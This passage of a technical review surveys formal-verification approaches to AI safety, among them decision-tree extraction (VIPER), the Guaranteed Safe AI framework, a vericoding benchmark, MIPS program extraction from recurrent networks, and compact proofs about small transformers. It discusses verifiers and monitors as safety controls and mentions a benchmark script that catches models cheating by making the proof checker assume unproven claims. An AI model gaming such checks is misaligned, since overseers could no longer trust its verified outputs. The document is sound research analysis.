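For Atari Pong they had no model of how the game moves from one state to the next, so they couldn't prove anything about winning or losing. Instead, they checked whether the tree's action stays the same when the state changes slightly. They did this for five states, and each check took under 3 seconds. For comparison, they trained a neural network and checked it at the same states with Reluplex, a solver for such networks. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

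VIPER trains a decision tree to copy a network's actions without examining how the network computes them. The Atari network plays from screen images, while the tree is given a few numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, so the tree has no counterpart to the network's computation for finding the ball. Ignoring the network's internals means the method takes little computation and applies widely, but the tree can become very large if thresholds don't separate the network's actions neatly. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189), and Bastani and colleagues report no proof about it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action can always be listed, but that people can't work through a deep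 tree.

### Networks for learning, code for running

Tegmark and Omohundro want to make the same replacement for systems far more capable than a Pong player. They argue that the power of neural networks comes from "their differentiability, not from their inscrutability". A network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so training can calculate which way to adjust each one. Python programs have no such gradient, and finding a good program means searching a set that grows exponentially with program length. But smoothness helps only during training. Once the weights are fixed, a network is one massively parallel way to compute a function, and they see no reason why traditional software shouldn't compute it as efficiently.

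Tegmark and Omohundro would move what the network has learned into proof-carrying code, George Necula's 1998 term for software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it satisfies a specification. This requires finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Machine learning is already better than people at finding algorithms for tasks such as translation. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. The code and the proof are the hard parts. Programmers have produced entire verified operating-system kernels by hand, such as seL4, but only with "gargantuan effort", so AI would have to do this work. Special hardware would run only code with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems "will generally not be neural networks", a prediction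 they call controversial.

Proposals include two ways to produce the code. A language model could write it directly, as a physicist who can predict how objects fall can also write down the equations. However, humans are the only species that does this well. Turning all of one's own tacit knowledge into code may take human-level general intelligence, and by the time an AI system has that, it may be too late for safety. Alternatively, a different AI system with full access to the trained network's weights could use mechanistic interpretability to recover the algorithm.

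Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property without a proof must have some violation, which a capable adversary may find. This is correct, but it applies to neural networks too. If a network on a real computer is safe on every input, then a proof of its safety exists, even if the proof has to check the inputs one at a time. Because the theorem doesn't limit the length of a proof, the case for code over networks has to be that proofs about code are short enough to find.

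The efficiency argument has a similar gap, because anyone can convert a trained network into traditional software by writing a loop that multiplies the input by the stored weights. That program runs about as fast as the network and is just as hard to verify. Replacement helps only if some other program performs as well and has a structure that makes it feasible to prove how it behaves.

### World model, specification and verifier

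The best-known framework for AI with safety proofs, presented in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), relies much less on extraction. The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and David Dalrymple, who was then at ARIA, a British public research funder.

The framework has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the vehicle, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The specification would be a ranked set of driving rules, plus a smaller core of rules for situations outside the model. Onboard monitors would check whether the model's assumptions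 still hold and hand control to a backup system if they don't.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component. On their scale for verifiers, ad hoc testing is level 1, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read is level 10. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. Their scale for world models runs from a learned black-box simulator to models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law. The highest level has no world model, because the specification holds in all possible worlds.

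The framework needs a world model because most harms are effects that a system's outputs have on the world. Without one, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. Bastani and colleagues could prove that a decision tree never loses at a toy version of Pong because they had equations for the game. They had no such equations for Atari Pong, so they could not prove the same result there.

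Dalrymple and colleagues' framework doesn't specify how the AI system works inside. If the verifier approves each output before it takes effect, an unreadable network can stay in use, and nobody has to extract a program from it. They call it "complementary" to replace networks, or key modules, with verifiable software, and they mention the same two routes as Tegmark and Omohundro, citing the Python programs that Michaud and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks. They also discuss extracting a readable policy and proving safety guarantees about it directly, which they count as an alternative to their framework because it uses no separate world model.

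Dalrymple and colleagues think this alternative could turn out easier or harder than their own approach, and they leave the question to experiment. It would be easier if nobody could build a good enough world model. It could be harder because a policy may be more complex than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so an interpretable model of the rules is easier to write than an interpretable strong player.

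The alternative may need a world model more often than this suggests. The toy Pong proof is about an extracted policy, but it still includes the physics of the ball. A readable policy is enough for a proof only when the specification concerns the output itself, as with sorting, addition or a limit on the speed a controller may command.

### Whether there is a program to find

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used Python testing library, doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He argues that people should use explicit software where it does perform better, but that this will leave a "residual" whose risks somebody will have to deal with in another way.

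A counting argument shows why some residual is likely. A language model stores many facts that don't follow from one another. A list of n yes-or-no answers can be filled in 2^n ways, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs are shorter than n − k bits. So fewer than one list in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than the list itself. If the answers to a billion questions were independent coin flips, the chance that any program could save more than 20 bits would be below one in a million. Real knowledge compresses far better than coin flips because it is full of patterns, but a program must still store whatever the patterns don't account for.

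That doesn't rule out verified code, because the extracted program could keep the facts in a data file. Tegmark and Omohundro write of extracting "knowledge and algorithms". A proof about a database program can hold whatever data the database contains. Such a proof would guarantee that the program returns what the file contains, but not that the contents are true.

Heuristics are harder, since they may not separate cleanly into data and algorithm. A skill could consist of thousands of overlapping rules of thumb, each right most of the time. The running robot's 9,757-node tree may be an example. Or the tree may be that large only because thresholds on single numbers are a bad language for describing smooth movement, in which case a better language would give a smaller program.

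Length alone doesn't prevent verification, however. The 769-node Pong tree is too big for anyone to follow, but checking its robustness took only seconds. The DAgger tree was ten times larger and took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so verification time grew roughly in proportion to size. The solver requires a program that splits into simple pieces, and a long program can do that. Length is a bigger problem for people, because they have to judge whether the program does anything undesirable that the specification fails to rule out.

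In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro were encouraged by findings that language models share recurring circuits and can sometimes be split into modules. These findings fall short of showing that a whole model can be rewritten as structured code. Researchers have since studied that question mainly in small transformers trained on artificial tasks.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs that treat its rounded arithmetic as exact are irrelevant. Tegmark and Omohundro would largely agree, since they propose replacing networks because networks are hard to verify. The argument is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the network and prove an extracted program equivalent to it.

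### Specifications that nobody can write yet

A proof about an extracted program is only as useful as the program's specification, and the critics have a stronger case on this point. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification works by deduction from complete sets of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't have such rules for the messy systems that matter. Engineers used formal tools on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tools guaranteed that the design would behave as intended, but not that the landing would succeed.

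Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that DNA synthesis machines should refuse to operate without a proof of safety. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both object to this example. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it in a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Hatfield-Dodds describes the science still needed as "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

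Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a more modest machine that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens. Building it is much closer to ordinary software verification, since it requires a list of forbidden sequences and a way to compare new orders with the list. The machine would give no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

Dickson also writes that the framework's advocates believe in failure rates of zero. In a comment on the article, Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't depend on zero failure rates, because a specification can itself allow a stated probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps relative to the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000,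 the bound is about 90 percent after 1,000 steps and about 37 percent after 10,000. Because the bound falls quickly, one remedy they suggest is to deploy a system for a limited time and verify it again before extending its run.

The formula doesn't specify where ε comes from. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least writes them down. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That seems plausible, but the accurate model might exist only in the system's weights. Extracting it in a form people could audit would be another extraction problem, probably harder than the one for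 Pong.

It isn't clear how to write a specification for open-ended behaviour. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post answering Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and others, suggests that the framework could handle systems capable of modelling and exploiting human psychology. A commenter asked for a sketch of a specification that forbids such exploitation, and asked how much economically valuable work would remain if these systems were used only on tasks with formal specifications. Another comment called it "risible" to claim that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. A reply conceded that most of the programme is in its infancy and defended a narrower part, the use of AI to improve software security.

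Dalrymple and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by having AI systems propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates differ. They also note that a property of the whole system can be easier to state than a property of its parts. Nobody can formally define which images contain a pedestrian, for example, but a rule against collisions can refer to positions and distances. They warn that a convenient stand-in for harm may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises against it. Like Tegmark and Omohundro, they recommend starting with cases that are easy to specify, such as computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. This order is sensible, but the objection still applies to cases that are harder to specify.

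When a program is extracted from a network, the network itself could serve as the missing specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, translating a program from C to Rust, where the specification is mostly that the new program must be equivalent to the old one. Using the network this way avoids having to define good behaviour, but it requires an equivalence proof, with all the difficulties of the previous section, and the program must reproduce the network's mistakes. Somebody could then read the code and look for problems, which may be very valuable, but there would be no proof that the code is safe.

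### How much interpretability the plan needs

The interpretability route also depends on a science that didn't exist in 2023, as Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged. They described the field as very small, with progress still coming mainly from people using hand-crafted techniques, and called for AI to automate the work. To measure progress, they proposed a benchmark of problems with known answers. A verified program, such as Quicksort written in Dafny, generates training data, a network learns the task from that data, and the extraction method must recover the algorithm or an equivalent one from the network. The benchmark would be a fair test of extraction methods, although it would favour them by including only tasks for which a short program is known to exist.

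Partial success is less useful for replacing a network than for other goals in interpretability. An explanation of nine tenths of what a network does may still reveal a dangerous flaw. But a program that covers nine tenths of the behaviour can't replace the network without losing the rest, and if the network is kept to handle the remainder, the deployed system still contains an unverified network. Developers could place a verified checker between that network and the world, but the checker would need a specification and perhaps a world model. The design would then be close to that of Dalrymple and colleagues, with or without the extracted program.

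Tegmark and Omohundro's main answer is that AI will speed all of this up. One objection, also raised by a commenter in the software-security exchange, is that much of the plan may work only once AI systems are so capable that it no longer matters. Dalrymple and colleagues partially reply that a system that finds proofs can train on mathematics and computer science alone and interact only with a proof checker, so it needs little knowledge of the outside world and has few ways to do harm. This helps with proving things about code, but a system that extracts algorithms from the weights of a general-purpose model would have to understand much more of the knowledge encoded in those weights.

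### AI systems that write verified code

Since 2023, the first of Tegmark and Omohundro's routes has become much easier to measure. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark (2025), collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested how often language models could write code that provably meets them. They coined "vericoding" in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal description without a proof that the code is correct.

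Each task gives the model a specification with gaps where the code and the proof belong. The model fills them in, and a proof checker either accepts the result or returns error messages, after which the model can try again. Most tasks allow five attempts. One task printed in the paper is to write a binary adder that works on inputs of any length. A separate script rejects attempts to cheat, such as inserting a command that makes the checker assume a claim that should be proved.

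Bursuc and colleagues ran nine models on tasks in three languages. Verus is an extension of the programming language Rust.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Dafny does much of the proving automatically, which probably explains part of the gap. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did worse in Lean because their Lean training consisted mostly of mathematics, and note that a human working in Lean sees the proof state continuously, whereas the models saw it five times. In all three languages, the models wrote implementations easily but had difficulty proving them correct. Arithmetic on large binary numbers, which includes the addition task, was among the hardest groups of tasks. With ten attempts per task, at least one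 model solved 48 percent of these tasks in Dafny, 13 percent in Lean and 5 percent in Verus.

Most solutions run to fewer than 100 lines, and success rates fell as solutions got longer, so the results are weak evidence about verified software on the scale of an operating system. However, the models date from 2025, and progress had been fast. On an older benchmark where the Dafny code is given and only the proof is missing, the best result rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. The rates in the table are better read as a lower limit on what current models can do.

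Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of the benchmark's successful solutions by hand. They found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from a different language. The proofs were valid, but they proved something other than what the benchmark's designers had intended. These specifications were for short, well-understood functions, and there would be many more ways to get a specification for a driving system wrong.

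Results like these make extraction less necessary where a complete specification exists. If a language model can write a verified adder on request, nobody needs to train a network to add and then recover the carry from its hidden states. The same holds for sorting, parsing and most of the security software that Tegmark and Omohundro want to see first.

Extraction is still useful where the specification covers safety but not skill, as with the driving controller that can obey its speed limit by never moving the car. The skill might be extracted from a trained network or learned by imitation, as in VIPER, or the network might keep driving while verified code checks its actions. AI systems that are good at proofs would help with all three approaches, because each ends with code that has to meet a specification. They would not remove the need to find out what the network has learned. The first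 substantial results on that question came from networks small enough for researchers to examine every hidden state.

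## Python programs extracted from recurrent networks in 2024

MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), the method of Michaud and colleagues, derives a program from a network's hidden states, whereas VIPER fits trees to a network's actions without using its weights. MIPS trains a small recurrent network on a task, looks for bits or integers in the hidden states, and writes a Python program that updates those values the same way the network does, without anyone having to inspect the network.

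MIPS outputs a program with variables and formulas, whereas older extraction methods produced a table with one row per state. For some tasks, the program is far smaller. For example, a finite-state machine that outputs the sum of the last five numbers in a list, with each number between 0 and 99, needs 100 million states to remember the previous four numbers. The program that MIPS extracted for this task has five variables.

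### Searching for a small network

The networks have the form introduced at the start, and both the update f and the output function g are small MLPs. Five integers fix a network's size: the length of the hidden state (up to 128), and the width (up to 256) and depth (up to 3) of each MLP. MIPS ranks all 75,497,472 combinations by simplicity. The depth of g matters most, followed by the depth of f, the length of the hidden state and the two widths.

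The search moves up this ranking in increasingly large steps, training five networks from different random starting weights at each one, until a network gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 sequences. It then bisects the ranking below that point to look for a simpler network that also succeeds. Because training depends partly on luck, the search finds a small network but not necessarily the smallest.

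The adder has two hidden numbers, one layer of four ReLUs in f, and no ReLUs in g. It has 33 adjustable numbers if every layer has constants as well as weights. A network that outputs the number from k steps back needs k + 1 hidden numbers, one for each value it has to store. The ranking treats a second hidden number as worse than any amount of extra width, which can lead to odd choices. For the parity of the last two bits, the search settled on a single hidden number and 229 ReLUs.

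### Tidying the weights

Even a very small network has weights that look random, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Suppose f contains no ReLUs, so that

hₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + Vxₜ + b

and g begins by computing Uhₜ + c. Take any invertible matrix A and replace every hidden state h with Ah. If we also replace W with AWA⁻¹, V with AV, b with Ab and U with UA⁻¹, every output stays the same. Training lands on one of these equivalent networks more or less at random, and MIPS converts it to a simpler one with five "normalizers", always in this order:

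1. Whitening rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. Its only purpose is to make the next step numerically stable.
2. The Jordan normal form makes W as nearly diagonal as possible, sometimes with 1s just above the diagonal, so that the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible.
3. The Toeplitz step uses the freedom that remains within each block of W to simplify V, so that an input enters at a single hidden number where possible.
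4. De-biasing removes constants from f that have no effect on later steps, and adjusts g to compensate.
5. Quantization rounds every weight or constant that lies within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

When f does contain ReLUs, MIPS computes W as though they weren't there.

The normalizers can greatly simplify an extracted program, as in the task of summing the last five numbers. Without them, the program starts its variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and nearly every line mixes several variables. With them, it puts the newest number in the first variable, shifts each older number to the next variable, and outputs the total. A Jordan block with zeros on its diagonal performs this shift.

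The Jordan form is very sensitive to small errors. For example, let W be a 2 × 2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal, 1 in the top right corner and δ in the bottom left. If δ is exactly 0, W is already in Jordan form and shifts one hidden number into the other. For any other δ, the Jordan form is diagonal, with entries √δ and −√δ, and the shift disappears. Trained weights are never exact, so MIPS treats δ as zero whenever it is below 0.7, which is a large tolerance compared with the entry of 1.

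### Finding bits and integers

MIPS next collects the hidden states that the network passes through on its training data. For the adder, 10,000 hidden states fall into four tight clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. In general, b bits produce 2^b clusters. The clusters are not labeled with the bits they represent, so MIPS tries every assignment of bit values to clusters and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

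In tasks with integers, the hidden states tend to form a lattice, a regular grid of points that may be stretched and skewed. Michaud and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5k + 0.2, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The value for k = 3 would be 4.7, which does not occur in the data.

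Euclid's algorithm finds the spacing. It divides the larger of two gaps by the smaller, replaces the larger gap with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Noise in the values can make the resulting spacing far too small. If the last value were 7.71, the last gap would be 1.51, and dividing it by 1.5 would leave 0.01. Since 0.01 divides both gaps, the algorithm would return a spacing of 0.01 and label the points with integers in the hundreds. MIPS therefore stops once the remainder falls below a threshold. It tries thresholds from 0.001 to 1 and keeps the lattice with the lowest description length, which penalises both large integers and poor fit.

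When the hidden state contains several numbers, MIPS uses areas or volumes to find the lattice. Differences between observed points span parallelograms, and the area of each is a whole multiple of the area of the lattice's smallest cell. Euclid's algorithm finds that smallest area, and applying the same sequence of divisions to the vectors gives the sides of the cell. If f is linear, MIPS can skip this and get the sides directly from the weights, because the hidden state is then a sum of the inputs multiplied by V, WV, W²V and so on.

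These labels are arbitrary, because the point labelled 1 could be labelled 0 or 99, and the integers could count down instead of up. The extracted programs contain the same arbitrary choices. For example, the program for a running total starts a variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the result.

### Finding formulas

Once every hidden state has a label, f and g become lookup tables. The adder's table for f has 16 rows, one for each of the four states combined with each of the four possible pairs of digits. MIPS then looks for short formulas that reproduce the tables:

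- For bits, it can always write out the combinations that produce a 1. If only the number of 1s among the inputs matters, it also tries formulas based on their sum, and it keeps whichever is shortest.
- For integers, it tries a linear formula and rounds the coefficients.
- If that fails, a brute-force search goes through formulas of up to six symbols, built from variables, constants and ten operations such as addition, remainder and absolute value. It accepts the first one that fits 100 data points.

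A fixed template supplies the loop over the input. Where the lattice has gaps, the formula also fills in rows that the network never produced on the training data, and these rows are guesses, though often good ones, about what the network would do.

For the adder, MIPS found the schoolbook rules given at the start, a method known as a ripple-carry adder. In the generated code, b is the carry and c and d are the two digits. To add 6 (0110) and 7 (0111), the program starts with the rightmost digits:

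| Step | c | d | Carry in | Sum of the three | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1101, or 13, when read from the last step to the first. The generated loop always runs ten times, so the inputs need six more zeros on the left.

The program for bitwise AND stores two bits between steps, although the task requires no memory. When the current digits differ, one of these bits records whether the previous pair was 0 and 0, which never affects the output. A programmer would have no reason to record this, so it is presumably left over from the network's hidden states.

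### Results on 62 tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers into a new list. They counted a task as solved if the Python program reached 100 percent accuracy on it. MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, solved 30. Both solved 19 of the tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11.

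The figure of 32 depends on how they chose the tasks. They wanted to measure extraction rather than training, so they discarded every task on which no network reached perfect accuracy. The success rate applies only to tasks that a small recurrent network can learn perfectly, and they don't report how many tasks they dropped. Many of the remaining tasks are also very similar. The 32 include six versions of "sum of the last k numbers", five of "the number k steps back", and a bit-shifting task that is the same as "the number one step back".

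The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is unequal and dated. GPT-4 Turbo saw one example from the training data and had three attempts to guess the rule and write the code, while the networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. Binary addition is among the 13 tasks that only MIPS solved, but GPT-4 Turbo probably failed because it couldn't recognise addition from a single example, since adders are standard textbook code. GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's latest model as of January 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Michaud and colleagues used the comparison only to ask whether the two approaches complement each other, and they note that the benchmark can't show MIPS to be better than language models.

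### Where extraction failed

Michaud and colleagues published a revised version in the journal *Entropy* in December 2024, which labels each task with the part of MIPS that should find its formulas. Counting by these labels shows that just over half of the successes are linear:

| Type of formula | Tasks | Solved | Examples of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, over integers | 18 | 17 | motion in a magnetic field |
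| Boolean | 15 | 10 | parity of the last four bits |
| Other integer formulas | 27 | 5 | addition in bases 3 to 7, sums modulo 4 to 8, majority, running minimum and maximum |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 | palindromes, reducing an image to black and white |

The five successes in the third row are absolute value, the difference between successive numbers, the absolute value of that difference, a test of whether two successive numbers are equal, and sums modulo 3.

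Michaud and colleagues give two explanations for the failures. The first is noise. For the task |current| − |previous|, the hidden states nearly form a lattice, but a few rows of the lookup table contain the wrong integer, so a search for an exact formula finds nothing, even though a person can still see the rule in the table. The second is that some networks store information in continuous variables instead of discrete ones, including those trained on the majority tasks, which require finding the number that has occurred most often so far. MIPS can't represent these variables because it assumes that every network is a finite-state machine.

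The six-symbol limit on formulas probably accounts for other failures. In base 3, the next digit is (b + c + d) % 3, where % gives the remainder. That takes seven symbols, four for the values and three for the operations. A running maximum can be written as (a + x + |a − x|)/2, but division isn't among the ten operations. The networks for these tasks are small and almost perfectly accurate, so the formula search is a more likely cause of failure than the networks. Parity of the last four bits may have failed because there are 21 trillion ways to label 16 clusters.

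The limit doesn't explain the failures on sums modulo 4 to 8, which need only five symbols. Those networks have between 2 and 67 hidden numbers, while the network for sums modulo 3 has one. When a network spreads the running sum over several hidden numbers, no single variable follows the simple formula. None of these explanations fits the network that outputs whether the number of bits so far is odd. It has one hidden number, no ReLUs and no measurable error, but MIPS still produced no correct program.

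*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous values by changing the network. Its Discrete Transformer stores separate numbers at each position instead of one long vector. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers into one. Each choice of what to read starts training as a blend of several options and gradually narrows to one. The extraction then tests whether an attention head always reads from a fixed distance back or always picks the largest or smallest value in a window. It fits each MLP with a formula, which can involve continuous values, and assembles the program by working backwards from the output.

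Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to MIPS on the discrete tasks on which both methods were tested. But their method can't be applied to existing models, because developers have to build the network for extraction from the start. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) instead starts from transformers already trained on synthetic tasks.

### What the Dafny proof covers

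Michaud and colleagues verified one of the 32 programs, the adder. They converted the Python code to Dafny, wrote a specification, and added the assertions and loop invariants that Dafny's prover needed. They did this by hand and write that it should ideally be automated. About a dozen lines of Python became 113 lines of Dafny, many of which convert between representations of binary numbers.

The theorem is that for any two arrays of exactly ten bits, the program's output equals their sum under Dafny's built-in addition for ten-bit numbers. Both additions drop a carry out of the last digit.

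Dafny also needs a loop invariant that specifies the carry in terms of the previous column's two input digits and its output digit. If both input digits were 1, the carry is 1, and if both were 0, it is 0. If they differed, the column passed on whatever carry came in, and its output digit was 0 exactly when that carry was 1.

The theorem covers only ten-bit numbers, which form 1,048,576 pairs. Michaud and colleagues nevertheless write that the proof covers "any" binary numbers, and Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about the same adder, claimed a proof for "any numbers whatsoever". The proof covers every input that the generated program is designed for, since its loop also runs exactly ten times, but running the program on all those pairs would establish the same thing. A proof for every length would need a loop that adapts to the input, a specification that isn't tied to ten-bit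 numbers, and an induction on the length. The invariant for the carry could stay the same.

The code that Dafny checked also differs from the code that MIPS generated. It uses true and false in place of 1 and 0. The Python program stores each digit in a variable and then appends it to a list, while the Dafny version declares the variable but never uses it, and writes the digit directly into an array. These differences look harmless, and the programs are short enough to compare line by line. With a much longer program, one would want a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour, or an extractor that writes Dafny code directly.

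The journal version's introduction presents formal verification as the main reason for turning networks into programs. Michaud and colleagues also added references to earlier work on extracting automata, and reported that the results don't depend much on the threshold for accepting a lattice. The main results and the Dafny proof stayed the same, and the adder is still the only program they verified.

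### From the program back to the network

The Dafny proof shows that the program meets a specification, so the evidence that the program agrees with the network consists of tests. Michaud and colleagues report that the network was perfectly accurate on a test batch and that the program solved the task. They don't report comparing the program directly with the network.

The test of the network is also weaker than it sounds, because the reported results show only that each network was perfect on at least one test batch. An adder network that gets 16 of the 1,048,576 pairs wrong would average one error per random batch of 65,536 pairs, and would have about a 37 percent chance of passing each batch. Over five batches, it would have about a 90 percent chance of passing at least once. The search makes it even more likely that a flawed network passes, because it trains many networks and looks for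 one that does.

MIPS is scored on whether the extracted program solves the task, so a program can count as correct even when it disagrees with its network, for example if the network makes a rare mistake that the extraction removes.

Even when a network and the program extracted from it are both right, their raw outputs can differ. For bitwise OR, the search chose a network without ReLUs, which cannot compute OR exactly. The training loss was ½ ln(1 + e²), where e is the error, so the network's reported loss of 0.0303 corresponds to an error of 0.25. The best such network outputs 0.25 when neither bit is 1, 0.75 when one is, and 1.25 when both are. All three round to the right answer, but none is exactly 0 or 1, so a proof that the network and program are equivalent would have to be about rounded outputs.

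Several steps of the extraction can also change the function. Whitening, the Jordan form and the Toeplitz step only change coordinates, but de-biasing preserves the function exactly only if the constants it removes have no effect on later steps, which MIPS checks using a tolerance. Quantization changes the function whenever it changes the value of a weight.

The parity network shows why a small change can matter. It has the same shape as Network A above, with one hidden number and two ReLUs. Suppose training had left it computing 0.995|h − x|. It would be correct on every string of up to 138 bits and first fail at 139, far beyond the ten-bit strings in the benchmark. Quantization would round 0.995 to 1, making the network correct at every length. A proof that the rounded network, or the program extracted from it, is correct at every length would therefore not hold for the original.

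A proof that the program is equivalent to the adder network would have to start from the original trained weights or show that each simplification preserves the rounded output. For ten-digit numbers, running the network and the program on every pair is enough. A proof for every length would need the invariant argument described earlier, with one region of hidden states around each of the four clusters, and a program that loops until the input ends.

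The proof would take very little computation for a network this small. There are 16 combinations of region and digit pair, and each takes four queries, one per side, if the regions are rectangles. For a given pair of digits, the four ReLUs divide the plane of hidden states into at most 11 pieces, and the network is linear on each. The proof therefore needs at most 704 small linear programs, plus checks that the starting state lies in the right region and that the output rounds correctly throughout each region. It could still fail if errors in the trained network's carry build up from step to step. Neither version of the paper reports such a proof or an exhaustive comparison.

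## Proofs about the network itself, guided by its mechanism

Michaud and colleagues proved that a program adds, but they only tested the network it came from. A theorem about the trained weights would cover the network itself. Researchers would still have to work out the network's mechanism, but they would use it to shorten the proof instead of writing it as separate code.

Gross and colleagues call the results compact proofs. Each consists of a verifier, which is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number between 0 and 1, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the verifier on a network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The argument is short and the same for every network, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs. The time people spend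 studying the network doesn't count. Gross explained in AXRP's episode *40* (2025), a podcast interview, that the arguments exist only on paper for now, although a proof assistant could check them.

### The largest of four numbers

The networks are the small transformers described at the start, which output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92 percent of lists.

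The simplest verifier runs the network on all 16.8 million lists, which takes about 140 trillion operations. It uses no knowledge of the mechanism, and its bound is the network's exact accuracy. Each further number in the list multiplies the work by more than 64. For lists of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that this verifier would need about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Checking only half of the lists would halve the computation, but it would prove an accuracy of at most 50 percent, because the verifier has to count every unchecked list as wrong.

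A better verifier uses the network's structure. The score of each possible answer is the sum of two parts. The direct path carries the last number in the list straight to the output, and the attention path adds a mixture of contributions from all four numbers. Multiplying the weight matrices together turns this into three tables with 64 rows and 64 columns:

- The attention table gives the attention that each possible last number pays to every number.
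- The output table gives the amount that each attended number adds to the score of every answer.
- The direct table gives the amount that the last number adds by itself.

Smaller tables hold the effects of a number's place in the list.

These tables show the mechanism. Attention hardly depends on the last number, but it grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number attended to increases by one, so 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as 47. In the output table, almost every number adds the most to its own score, so the network copies what it attends to. The exceptions are roughly the seven smallest numbers, and only about 0.01 percent of lists contain nothing larger. The direct path and a number's position in the list matter very little.

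An interpretability study could stop after finding that the parts its explanation leaves out matter very little, but a proof must account for them because together they might cause errors on some lists. The verifier therefore assumes that every unexplained part takes whatever value would hurt accuracy most.

The first compact proof relies on a property of attention. Fix the largest number in the list, the last number and some wrong answer. Let w(t) be the attention that a number t receives before the softmax scales the shares to sum to one. Let v(t) be the amount that t adds to the wrong answer's score minus the amount it adds to the right answer's, and let d be the same difference for the direct path. The wrong answer can win only if

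d + [w(t₁)v(t₁) + … + w(t₄)v(t₄)] / [w(t₁) + … + w(t₄)] ≥ 0

Every w is positive, so multiplying by their sum doesn't change the sign, and the condition becomes

w(t₁)(v(t₁) + d) + … + w(t₄)(v(t₄) + d) ≥ 0

Each place in the list now has a separate term. If we fix the largest and last numbers and choose the rest freely, the total is greatest when all the remaining places hold the same number. The network is therefore right on a list if it is right on every simpler list that keeps the original's largest and last numbers and fills the other places with copies of one number from the original. There are fewer than 200,000 such simpler lists, ignoring order, and the verifier uses the worst case for the effect of order.

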